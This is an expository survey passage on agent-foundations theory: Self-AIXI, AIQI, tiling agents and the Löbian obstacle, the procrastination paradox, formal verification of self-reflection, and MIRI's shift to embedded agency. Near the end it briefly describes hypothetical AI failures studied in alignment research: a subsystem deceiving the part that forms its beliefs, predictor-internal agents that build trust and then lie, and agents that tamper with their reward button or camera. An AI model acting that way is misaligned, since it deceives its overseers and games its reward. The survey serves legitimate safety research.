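Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power. It can consider agents as powerful as itself, but only because neither it nor they ever run out of time. Querying the oracle takes no time and produces no heat, so the model doesn't help with the Heating Up game. Wyeth and Hutter regard the unlimited computing power as the model's main limitation, and say it is unclear how such an agent would approach improving itself.

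### Agents that are unsure of their own policy

AIXI works out all its later actions in advance, so it never has to predict what it will do. People are less sure of themselves. You can plan to go running tomorrow and still doubt that you will. In 2023, Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which has beliefs about its own policy as well as about its environment. After the history $h$, it chooses the action

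$$\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $\xi$ is a mixture of the environments it might be in and $\zeta$ is a mixture of the policies it might be following. $Q$ is the expected total reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI's equation has a maximum for every future cycle, but this one has a maximum only for the next action.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 6 now, or open a door to a room where it can choose between a reward of 10 and a reward of 0. AIXI opens the door, because it will take the 10. Self-AIXI opens it only if it thinks it has more than a 60% chance of taking the 10. At first it may not think so. But every choice it makes adds to a record of choosing whatever looks best, and its model of itself can learn this pattern and apply it to the room. Self-AIXI can therefore come to predict the choices AIXI would reach by planning.

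Self-AIXI also has a model of itself, so unlike AIXI, it can represent the possibility that it might be following a policy of acting sensibly until an anvil lands on its processor and at random afterwards. It can give this policy some probability, but it would still need evidence to give it much weight.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI eventually behaves like AIXI, but they had to assume that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers. This is the grain of truth problem for a single agent. Wyeth and colleagues show that a reflective oracle solves this problem. Sharing an oracle is easier to defend in the single-agent case, because the only other user is the agent's model of itself.

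The original argument also needed a technical condition on how the agent behaves after actions it would not have chosen. Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown that any combination of policies and environments meets this condition. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove the condition by making Self-AIXI occasionally take a random action. The agent will then sometimes open the door and learn what it does in the room. Kim and Lee prove that, given a grain of truth, this version eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible value, where the margin depends on how often the agent acts at random.

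They also introduce AIQI, the first agent without a model of its environment that researchers have proved to be nearly optimal in this general setting. AIQI predicts the total reward that will follow each available action, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It can't check a prediction until all the rewards in the total have arrived, so it uses several predictors in rotation. By the time a predictor's turn comes, the totals it learns from are complete.

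The theorem gives settings that are enough for AIQI to come within a chosen distance of the best value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, each cycle's reward counts for 10% less than the one before, and the chosen distance is 0.1. AIQI can then act at random once in every 1,000 cycles, add up rewards over 66 cycles, round the sum down to the nearest thousandth, and rotate among 104 predictors. The theorem doesn't specify how long AIQI will take to learn.

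AIQI needs a grain of truth even when it is the only agent in its world, because the rewards that follow an action depend on what it does next. Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle to provide one. But AIQI can still misjudge an action's value when it learns from another agent's choices. Suppose AIQI can take a reward of 6 or open a door to a room where it can choose between 0 and 10. If another agent has been making AIQI's choices and has always taken the 0 in the room, even though the 10 was visible, AIQI may conclude that opening the door is worth nothing and take the 6. AIXI would open the door and take the 10.

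### Predicting actions and percepts together

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so its own actions are never evidence about the world. Joint AIXI instead uses a single mixture of programs to predict both itself and the world.

Researchers turned to reflective AIXI partly because they presumed that joint AIXI would fail. Wyeth and Hutter's results don't settle whether it does. For a world in which each percept copies the action before it, they adapted a 2011 theorem about predicting every second bit of a sequence when an adversary chooses the others. They showed that no program can produce a sequence of actions that prevents joint AIXI from learning the rule. Joint AIXI isn't a program, so this doesn't rule out its choosing such a sequence, and nobody knows whether it ever would.

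The rescaled version, which can learn any deterministic world, differs only in how it treats missing probability. If the mixture gives the next bit a 0.5 probability of being 0 and a 0.3 probability of being 1, this version divides both by their sum, 0.8, to get 0.625 and 0.375.

Wyeth and Hutter also mention a mixture that scores each program only by how well it predicts the percepts, given the actions. This mixture assigns any record of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ordinary AIXI assigns, so it too would learn the copying rule. It still includes hypotheses in which the same laws produce the agent's actions and its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter describe it only in an aside and don't analyse how an agent using it would behave.

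### Cooperation between similar agents

The agents modelled by Meulemans and colleagues also predict actions and percepts together, but they use a wider class of hypotheses. Each hypothesis, called a universe, generates the agent's own actions as well as its percepts, and may contain other agents that are trying to predict this one. Meulemans and colleagues consider their model agents a useful idealisation of current AI systems built on large predictive models, which also learn to predict sequences of actions and observations.

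If an agent's beliefs about itself and others are connected, its own choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose it plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, and believes that the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability $s$. Its expected payoff is

$$3s\ \text{ for cooperating},\qquad s+5(1-s)=5-4s\ \text{ for defecting}$$

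so it does better to cooperate if $s$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. For an exact copy, $s$ is 1, and cooperating yields 3 while defecting yields 1.

This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes. The agent's choice has no effect on its copy's choice, and whatever the copy does, defecting gives a payoff 1 or 2 higher than cooperating. Causal decision theory therefore recommends defecting, which is also what each agent does in the Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential theory partly because it allows this cooperation, and partly because existing AI models estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent the effect of an intervention.

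The agents that Meulemans and colleagues study don't need to be told that others are similar to them. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe an agent. Describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000 bits, but describing two copies of one agent takes little more than 1,000. A prior that favours short programs therefore favours universes in which agents resemble each other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. That alone does not guarantee cooperation, since a weak connection might leave $s$ well below 71%.

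Conditioning on an action also requires the agent to give that action a nonzero probability. Meulemans and colleagues assume that every possible history has a probability above zero, which they call a "grain of uncertainty". This avoids dividing zero by zero, but the result may still be misleading for actions the agent almost never takes, as in the cosmic ray example.

Given a grain of truth, these agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then close to the best one given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions are connected with those of others. Beliefs that the agent never tests may be wrong. For example, an agent could keep cooperating because it thinks that if it defected, the other agent would too, when in fact the other would cooperate regardless. Under further conditions, the agents approach an embedded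 equilibrium, in which their policies are best given how similar they really are.

To provide the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues need a class of universes that includes universes containing such agents. One solution extends the theory of reflective oracles, and the other replaces the oracle with a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can use. They prove that such a predictor exists. If two agents use it, each agent's prediction of the other accounts for the other's prediction of it, and so on to any depth.

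These agents treat themselves as part of the world when they make predictions, but they still consider every computable universe, which takes unlimited computing power. They also compare policies only by the action each one picks for each history, so the Heating Up game is as much of a problem for them as for AIXI.

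## An agent that designs its successor

A reflective oracle lets agents predict others as powerful as themselves. An agent that wants to improve itself by writing a new version of its program faces a harder task, because it has to judge a program meant to be smarter than it is. It should hand over control only if it has good reason to expect the new version to serve the same goals.

### Checking a successor by running it

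An agent with unlimited computing power can easily decide whether to install a proposed successor. It simulates the successor in every situation the successor might meet, works out the consequences of each action, and installs the successor if the agent likes the results.

But only an agent with more computing power than its successor can simulate it on every possible observation. Suppose the successor will compute for a trillion steps before each action and might receive any of 1,000 observations. To simulate its response to each one, the agent has to run a thousand trillion steps. An agent that can do this is checking something weaker than itself, so it never has to trust anything smarter.

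Logical omniscience removes the problem in the same way. The successor's actions follow from its code, so an omniscient agent that knows the code also knows the actions. If there are four possible observations and two possible responses to each, the successor can behave in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and the agent knows which one it will get. Knowing that the successor is rational then gives the agent no information beyond a list of four actions, one for each observation. AIXI doesn't need the list, because its equation assumes that every later choice will maximise the same sum.

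Deep Blue's programmers were in a more realistic position. They could not predict its moves, since otherwise they could have beaten the world champion themselves. But they knew how it searched the game tree, and as *Vingean reflection* explains, this gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would be good at it.

In a 2015 report, MIRI used the name "Vingean principle", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for the idea that an agent can reason about smarter successors only abstractly, because it would have to be just as smart to work out exactly what they would do. Vingean reflection is reliable reasoning about a successor under this restriction. In formal models, the agent may refer to its successor's actions only in general statements. For example, it may prove that whatever its successor observes, the successor's action will be at least as good as doing nothing, but it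 may not rely on a list of the actions. The usual theory of expected utility has no such restriction, because it assumes logical omniscience.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the simplest case, in which an agent builds a successor much like itself. They called such agents "tiling" because each approves another with a similar design and the same goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced their draft in 2013 and credited two MIRI workshops with refining the work.

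MIRI's agents reason by formal proof. MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. But an agent can use a proof to establish something about everything a program will ever do without running it, and the Vingean principle requires this kind of abstract reasoning.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with two parts. A clever but untrusted "suggester" proposes an action, along with a proof that the action is at least as good as some safe default, such as doing nothing. A simple "verifier" checks the proof, and the agent takes the action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise. The proofs use a fixed formal theory $T$, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

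Engineers who believe the theorems of $T$ are true have good reason to trust this agent, even if they don't trust the suggester. Suppose the agent considers a successor with a better suggester, the same verifier and an equally good default.

1. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove in $T$ that, whatever the successor observes, its action will be at least as good as the default.
2. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will either take the default or find a proof in $T$ that its action is at least as good.
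3. If the successor takes the default, there is nothing more to show.
4. If it finds a proof, the agent still has to get from "$T$ proves that this action is good enough" to "this action is good enough".
5. Since it doesn't know which action that will be, it needs $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ for every sentence $\varphi$ of this form, where $\Box\varphi$ means that $T$ proves $\varphi$.
6. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove such an implication only if it can prove $\varphi$ itself.

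So the agent can't approve the successor, although the change is obviously safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. The engineers' argument for trusting the agent is correct, but the agent can't use it to trust a machine of the same design.

A theory's axioms can include all these implications about the theory itself, but the result is useless. If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", the implication amounts to the claim that $T$ is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem a theory like this that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the theory would also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, which absurdly makes the default the worst policy available.

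The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that rewriting is better than leaving the code alone. Like the agent above, it can't prove that a successor with the same proof system is safe. It also has trouble evaluating the option of leaving its code alone. The machine can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory is inconsistent, the machine might later accept a faulty proof for a plan that happens to be the best one possible. Fallenstein and Soares argue that because the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying the same.

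### A chain of weaker theories

The simplest escape is for each agent to use a stronger theory than its successor. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and build each further theory by adding the missing implications about the one before:

$$T_{n+1}=T_n+\text{all sentences of the form }\ \Box_{T_n}\varphi\to\varphi$$

An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, because $T_7$ lets the agent infer that a statement is true from the fact that $T_6$ proves it. The successor can approve one that uses $T_5$, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent is using $T_0$ and can't justify an eighth by this argument.

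The designers could start with $T_{1000}$ instead, but they would still have to decide in advance how many times the agent may rewrite itself. Each generation also accepts fewer proofs than its parent did. A successor may be much better at finding proofs, but it can't act on some conclusions that its parent could have acted on.

In 2013 Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories that avoids the countdown. All their theorems are true, and each theory can prove that the next one is right about sentences that a computer could check one case at a time, such as "at every time $t$, the AI has not destroyed the world by $t$". An agent using one theory can design a successor that uses the next, and this can continue forever.

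Discounting can put a comparison of two plans over an endless future into this form. Suppose no reward is above 1, and the weights on successive rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After ten steps, the rest of the future can add at most 1/1,024. "Plan A is worth at least as much as plan B" then becomes a list of finite checks. At each cut-off, A's weighted rewards so far, plus the most it could still earn, must be at least as large as B's weighted rewards up to any cut-off.

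This improves on seven rewrites, but the agent still only looks for something at least as good as a default. Demski and Garrabrant note that the results on Vingean reflection cover only limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for an acceptable action rather than the best one.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent that trusts its successors too easily has the opposite problem. Suppose its only goal is for someone to press a button, no matter when. Each day it can press the button or leave it for an identical agent, which faces the same choice the next day. The agent leaves the button if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it.

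On Monday the agent reasons, "If I leave the button, then tomorrow I will either press it or have proved that a later agent will. I trust my proofs, so in both cases an agent will press the button, and I can safely leave it today." The agent is in the same position on Tuesday and every day after that, so it always reaches the same conclusion and no agent ever presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. The argument applies to any agent that trusts its successor's reasoning as much as its own, whether or not that reasoning consists of proofs.

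A commenter on the post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* argued that the paradox is just a recursion with no base case, and asked why it needed solving. A deadline would supply a base case. If the button stops working after Friday, Friday's agent can't rely on Saturday's, so it presses the button, and Monday's agent was right to wait.

The chain of weaker theories also supplies a base case. If the agent starts with $T_7$ and moves down one theory a day, it leaves the button unpressed for seven days. On the eighth day, it uses $T_0$ and presses the button because it can't justify waiting any longer. An agent that uses ZFC from the start presses on the first day because it can't trust the next day's proofs. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents the paradox for this agent, and Fallenstein and Soares warn that a solution to the obstacle must not reintroduce it.

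A small penalty for delay would also help. If the button is worth 1 today and 0.99 tomorrow, Monday's argument shows only that waiting is worth at least 0.99, which doesn't justify waiting. Most real tasks have deadlines or lose value with time, so a real machine seems unlikely to put off a task forever for exactly this reason. The paradox matters more as a test of reasoning, because every day the agent proves that someone will press the button, and this is false. A person would see that the button needs pressing today, so the model has left out something about how people reason. It is also hard to know which other falsehoods an agent would prove if it trusted its successors on these terms.

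### Reflective reasoning in a theorem prover

For several years, researchers worked on these ideas only on paper. Fallenstein worried that theory alone might give them a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties were, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist then at Cambridge, began to build a version in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL).

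*Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) uses a copy of HOL defined inside HOL. Kumar and others had already proved that any theorem of this inner HOL is true in every model of it, where a model gives its symbols meanings that fit the axioms. The new software builds a model in which each inner expression means the same as its outer counterpart. A sentence provable in the inner HOL is then true in the outer one, which is the step the Löbian obstacle blocks.

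Gödel's theorem rules out doing this without an additional assumption. The outer HOL has to assume that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations of set theory. The inner HOL can't use this assumption, so the method works only once.

To repeat the step, Fallenstein and Kumar used a technique called model polymorphism. They imagine an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. Call a version "safe for $t$ updates" if it and the versions it leads to behave safely through $t$ updates. The system installs a new version only if it has a proof of the following statement:

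*For every* $t$*, if there are* $t$ *nested large cardinals, the new version is safe for* $t$ *updates.*

To show that the original system is safe for 11 updates, we have to show that every version it installs is safe for 10. The required proof establishes this assuming 10 large cardinals, and going from "provable" to "true" takes one more, so 11 cardinals are enough for 11 updates. The original system therefore meets the same condition that it imposes on its replacements. Each new version can use the same argument, even one that changes the replacement rule itself, so the number of further updates allowed doesn't shrink with each replacement. Somebody still has to believe that there are $t$ nested large cardinals for every $t$, which follows from a stronger assumption that is fairly common in set theory.

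Most of the work was on problems the theory didn't cover. MIRI reported that the most important unexpected difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition apply to many types of object. Equality, for example, applies to numbers, to lists of numbers and to lists of lists. The software had to find every type at which a formula used a definition, give the definition a suitable meaning for each, and label the results to keep them distinct. This automation took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.

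The next stage was to build an agent. The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* describes a $36,750 grant for a toy model of agents that reason about changing themselves. Kumar and Fallenstein chose Botworld, a grid on which robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy one another. They wanted a robot, with a suggester and a verifier, that could turn itself into a provably safe robot of the same design.

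By January 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein had a formal definition of Botworld, a design for the robot and part of a proof that the design was correct. In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (2017), they explain what slowed them down. The robot has to run whatever program its suggester contains, but verifying a program that runs other programs on demand was still a research question, so they had to paste the suggester's code into the robot's. Each of the suggester's proofs also needed its own copy of Botworld, of the robot's goals and of the machinery for model polymorphism. The software's running time grew faster than the number of definitions, so these proofs were very slow to process. The proof checker they planned to use inside the robot was also unfinished.

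Kumar and Fallenstein concluded that building the robot looked possible but would take more effort than they had expected. They estimated four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the tools they used.

### Does the obstacle depend on proofs?

People make plans that depend on their future selves, without proving anything. Critics of this research therefore suspect that the Löbian obstacle is an artefact of studying agents that act only on proofs, and that ordinary uncertain reasoning avoids it.

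One reply is that people haven't had to rewrite themselves many times. If ordinary judgement misses a change that corrupts an agent's goals once in a million rewrites, we should expect about 1,000 such changes over a billion rewrites. An agent that wanted to keep its goals would need far more confidence in each rewrite, and formal proof is the best-known source of such confidence for claims about computer code. This argument is good if the agent will make a vast number of separate rewrites, but much weaker if it will make only a few dozen and test each carefully.

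Replacing proofs with probabilities has not clearly solved the problem either. In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz designed a probabilistic logic to get around the Löbian obstacle. The next year, Fallenstein found that an agent using it puts off pressing the button in almost the same way as one that uses proofs. A logical inductor comes to approximately trust its own later prices, but this doesn't extend to a successor with a different design.

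The research note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* considers an agent that can't tell exactly which action its future self will think best. A 2025 paper had assumed that the agent makes no such error. The note allows an error and shows that it carries over to the agent's decision without growing. If the agent's estimate is off by 0.02, for example, changing itself can look better than staying as it is by at most 0.02. This bound does not guarantee tiling, which also requires the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns. The error must shrink for all the self-modifications the agent might consider, since each could change what its future self observes.

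Two papers treat the obstacle as a limit to work within. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It argues that self-improving systems lack an accurate model of how they process inputs, make mistakes and respond to changes in themselves. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) relates the obstacle to other limits on what programs can work out about programs. It also shows that a system can get worse at its real objective while improving on a stand-in measure, even if its goals never change. Proving that a successor has the same goals would not prevent this.

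A system might also avoid the Löbian obstacle by leaving one part of itself unchanged. In the discussion under *seeking collaborators*, a post about renewed work on tiling agents, a commenter agreed that the obstacle matters for an AI that redesigns itself all the way to superintelligence, but was more excited about systems whose top level stays fixed while everything below it becomes very powerful, because their good behaviour might be easier to prove.

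*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes working software of roughly this kind. It is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and it can change its own rules while it runs. A person or a language model proposes a change along with a proof, which the proof checker Lean checks. The proof must show that the change adds to what the interpreter can do without altering any existing result. For example, the interpreter accepted a rule that lets a number act as multiplication, so that "(2 3 4)" gives 24, because the rule leaves existing results such as "(+ 1 2)" = 3 unchanged. It rejected a rule that would have doubled every numerical result.

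The division of labour is the same as between the suggester and the verifier, and language models now make proposals with proofs much easier to produce. The interpreter can even change its rules for accepting changes if another set of rules, one level up, permits it. But Lean's core, which checks the proofs, sits outside the interpreter and stays the same, so the interpreter never has to approve a replacement for it. The guarantee is also narrower than the one Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted, since it protects old results but does not cover whether new behaviour serves a goal. Amin lists the theory of repeated reflection among the open questions.

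## How MIRI's research moved to embedded agency

For years, MIRI's researchers worked under separate headings on most of the problems in the preceding sections. They had no single name for all of these problems until 2018.

### From forum posts to a research agenda

Bensinger argued against Cartesian agents in forum posts in 2013 and 2014, including the dialogue between Xia and Rob B. By the end of 2014, the argument was part of a formal research plan. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked what theory people would need to safely build an AI smarter than themselves.

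They named three requirements: the AI should reliably pursue whatever goals it has, let its programmers correct their mistakes, and have good goals. Most of the agenda is about the first requirement, which they divided into four topics. "Realistic world-models" covered agents that learn and act inside a physical world, including naturalized induction. "Decision theory" covered how to identify the best action when the agent's code already determines what it will do. "Logical uncertainty" covered calculations an agent can't finish, and "Vingean reflection" covered successors it can't predict.

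In choosing these topics, Soares and Fallenstein looked for important problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that would help with safety in particular, and that nobody could safely leave for a later AI to solve. For example, they left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because many researchers were already working on it.

Soares and Fallenstein took Shannon's work on chess as their model. In an 1836 essay on a famous chess-playing automaton, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Shannon supplied the idea Poe lacked, a tree of possible moves. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to supply the missing ideas for intelligence in general. They granted that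 engineers have often built things before anyone had a theory of them, but thought that some of the theory should come first when mistakes could kill people.

MIRI also wrote six reports to explain the agenda. The fifth, Soares's report on the Heating Up game, came out in January 2015. MIRI introduced it as a study of an agent "embedded within the real world" that has to reason about an environment larger than itself.

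### The machine-learning agenda

In May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced a second agenda, based on the possibility that methods similar to the machine learning of the time would be enough to create general AI. Half the research team planned to spend most of its time on this agenda for at least a year. Deep learning had recently shown that fairly simple neural networks could be powerful and general. MIRI also expected the new topics to make it easier to collaborate with machine-learning researchers.

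*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) described eight problems. One was how a system could notice that its training data were ambiguous. If every training photograph with a tank is cloudy and every one without a tank is sunny, a classifier should ask for help when it sees a tank in the sun. Another was how a system could make new examples of something without drifting to extremes. A system that has seen many burritos should not produce tiny ones just because they are cheaper and still count as burritos.

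In August, MIRI (2016) still planned to divide its time between the two agendas, but the new one soon stalled. Jessica Taylor, who led it, later explained that she had chosen problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable, without a strong intuition about how to make progress. Researchers on the older agenda had started with such an intuition. Before logical induction, for instance, they could suspect that some method would give good probabilities in the long run.

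It was also unclear what would count as a solution to the new problems. One goal was to build a system that puts a strawberry in the room, even though tricking its own camera into showing one would be easier. Taylor wasn't sure that this problem had a recognisable mathematical statement. She did some work on ambiguous data but came to think it was probably a dead end.

Taylor also wrote that although she was officially in charge of the new agenda, she mostly did other things, including some of the mathematics of logical induction. That work, which MIRI announced that September, belonged to the older agenda. In *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), the reviewer, who had thought the turn to machine learning was a mistake, concluded from MIRI's publications that its direction had changed less than expected.

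### What outside reviewers thought

In 2016, while considering a grant to MIRI, the Open Philanthropy Project asked four of its technical advisers and eight outside experts to review three of MIRI's recent papers anonymously. Soares (2016) quoted their criticisms and replied to them in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*.

One of the papers was Fallenstein and Kumar's work on the HOL theorem prover. The other two were early steps towards logical induction. One of these showed how to respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. The other showed how to learn from patterns, so that a reasoner who had seen many digits of pi would consider a 5 and a 3 equally likely at some distant position. The simplest methods for these two aims conflicted, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

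The reviewers were not very impressed. One outside expert liked the general area but found the specific problems unexciting, and thought MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities". Another thought the paper on patterns added very little to existing knowledge. Soares agreed with nearly all of that review and said neither of the two early papers was compelling on its own. A third expert found gaps in a proof but suspected the researchers could repair them. Soares admitted the proof was lax, and Taylor published clarifications.

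Before the reviews came in, Soares had sent the funder his forecasts. For the paper on patterns, he gave an 8% chance that the outside experts would call it good, 57% that they would be indifferent and 35% that they would call it bad. He also said he would be quite surprised if they found serious technical flaws. He was right to expect a cool reception but did not anticipate the trouble with the proof.

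The reviewers also questioned whether the research was relevant. One of the funder's advisers doubted that the Löbian obstacle would be a problem for practical AI systems, which would rely mostly on rules of thumb and use proofs only where they helped. Soares replied that a rule of thumb approximating a failed method will probably fail too. This is reasonable if good rules of thumb approximate some general method, but they may not. People mostly manage to trust their own reasoning, as Soares pointed out, and nobody has identified a general method that people approximate when they do this.

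Another adviser objected to theorems about long-run behavior and wanted to know whether a given system was behaving reasonably now. The adviser's better example of useful work was a recent correction to Q-learning, a popular way to train systems with rewards. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good its options are, and correcting this also improved performance. Soares agreed that such work was valuable but expected other researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

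Soares thought most of the disagreement came from two of his beliefs. He expected it to be very hard to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he thought basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. A review of three papers could not settle either question. In December 2017, MIRI (2017) reported that the Open Philanthropy Project had awarded it $3.75 million over three years.

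### New headings

In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), staff said they now thought general AI was somewhat more likely to arrive before 2035. They also planned to explore new research directions and keep that work private at least until late 2017, because some of it might help people build dangerous AI sooner.

MIRI's public research in decision theory had also moved from formal proof to probability and fixed-point theorems, as in logical induction and reflective oracles. Taylor, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat had begun to study a danger in prediction methods like Solomonoff's. A predictor that considers every program will consider some that contain agents with goals of their own. Such an agent could predict accurately for years to gain influence, then make a false prediction when doing so served its goals. MIRI noted that this problem didn't fit well under any heading of the 2014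 agenda.

By December 2017, Garrabrant had sorted the work into four new categories, which MIRI (2017) listed as decision theory, naturalized world-models, robust delegation and subagent avoidance. By March 2018, "subagent avoidance" had become "subsystem alignment", and in November 2018 Garrabrant replaced "naturalized" with "embedded". MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) describes him as having "refactored" the agenda, a programming term for reorganising code without changing what it does.

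### Alexei and Emmy

MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced "Embedded Agency", a series by Garrabrant and Demski that they later turned into a paper. The series begins with two characters. AIXI is a good model of the first, Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself.

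Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which this complicates her life:

- She has no clear channels for input and output.
- She is smaller than her world.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself.
- She is made of parts, and the parts are similar to the rest of the world.

The complications overlap. For example, Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts. A world much larger than she is might also contain copies of her, which makes it harder to say where she ends. Each complication suggests one of the four subproblems, but Demski and Garrabrant regard the subproblems as aspects of a single problem.

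**Decision theory** is the study of what it means for Emmy to choose. It includes the five-and-ten problem and questions about what she would have done if she had seen something different. Suppose Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who reasons well, then honestly states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars.

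If Alice draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents each time. Before the draw she would want to commit to never showing her card, but once she holds a low card she is tempted to show it.

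Under updateless decision theory, Alice keeps the secret, as she would have chosen to do in advance. But this requires her earlier self to have foreseen every situation she might face. An agent smaller than its world can't do that, because it will sometimes face possibilities it hadn't thought of.

**Embedded world-models** covers realizability, logical uncertainty, naturalized induction, and models that affect what they describe. For example, if you are mapping an unfinished road and the builders will look at your map and then put the road somewhere else, any map you draw will be wrong.

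A small agent also has to think in terms of large objects such as tables and chairs, because it can't keep track of every atom. It needs a way to switch to a more detailed model when the details matter, even though the two models may contradict each other. Standard probability theory gives little guidance on how to do this.

**Robust delegation** is the problem of creating a more capable successor that can be trusted with one's goals. It includes Vingean reflection, but trust is only part of the difficulty. An agent can rarely say exactly what it wants, so it may have to give its successor a measurable target that only roughly matches the real goal. The harder the successor pursues the target, the more the two tend to diverge, an effect called Goodhart's law.

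Demski and Garrabrant describe four ways in which pursuing a target can fail to achieve the goal it stands for. The target may be only a rough guide to the goal, so if you pick basketball players by height alone, they will probably play worse than you hoped. Pursuing the target very hard can lead to unfamiliar situations where the target is no longer related to the goal. The target may also be correlated with the goal without causing it, as umbrellas are with rain, so carrying an umbrella won't make it rain. Finally, another agent may manipulate the target.

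One partial remedy, called quantilization, is to optimise less hard by choosing at random from the fraction $f$ of actions that look best. Suppose that, across a large collection of possible actions, your estimates of their value are wrong by at most $c$ on average. Even if all of the error is concentrated in the fraction you choose from, you overestimate your choice by at most $c/f$ on average. If $c$ is 0.01, choosing from the best 10% limits the expected overestimate to 0.1, and choosing from the best 1% limits it to 1. The method depends on having a trustworthy collection of actions to start with, and an agent that uses it has no particular reason to keep using it when it rewrites itself.

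An agent can behave badly even with a perfect description of where to find its goal. An agent rewarded by a button will have an incentive to control the button. Giving the agent a utility function to apply to imagined outcomes removes this incentive, because the current function gives a low score to plans to tamper with it. But if the function refers to what people want, the agent might give them a drug that makes them want nothing except the drug.

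**Subsystem alignment** is about conflicts inside the agent. Suppose one part of an agent forms beliefs, and another chooses actions that the first part expects to go well. If the second part becomes much more capable, it may find it easier to deceive the first than to achieve good outcomes. Similarly, an agent that builds houses might create a helper whose only goal is to build stairs, and the helper might build them at the expense of the house.

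Such conflicts can also arise by accident. A search through a large enough set of programs may find one that also searches for ways to achieve a goal, which Demski and Garrabrant call a mesa-optimizer. For example, a search for a program that makes good pizza might find one whose goal is to knead dough. Pursuing that goal produces pizza in testing, but in new circumstances it might produce a lot of dough instead of pizza.

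### Deconfusion

Soares explained in *2018 Update* (November 2018) that MIRI did not expect solutions to these problems to show directly how to build a safe AI. MIRI's aim was "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense.

His example was infinity. As a ten-year-old, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in similar ways, but later mathematicians worked out clearer concepts that an ordinary student can now learn. Soares valued logical induction for the same reason. It provided a theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, which nobody could write down a few years earlier.

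MIRI was also working on new directions with the same purpose. Its researchers were writing software to test their ideas and looking for foundations for AI that would be easier to understand than those of current machine learning. They would keep most of their results private by default. Soares worried that a good theory of safe AI might also help people build unsafe AI. He also said that researchers reported thinking more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private, and that explaining half-formed ideas takes a lot of time.

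Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism. It also made MIRI's progress hard to judge. In the same post, he said he had come across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem. He gave no details, and said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually."
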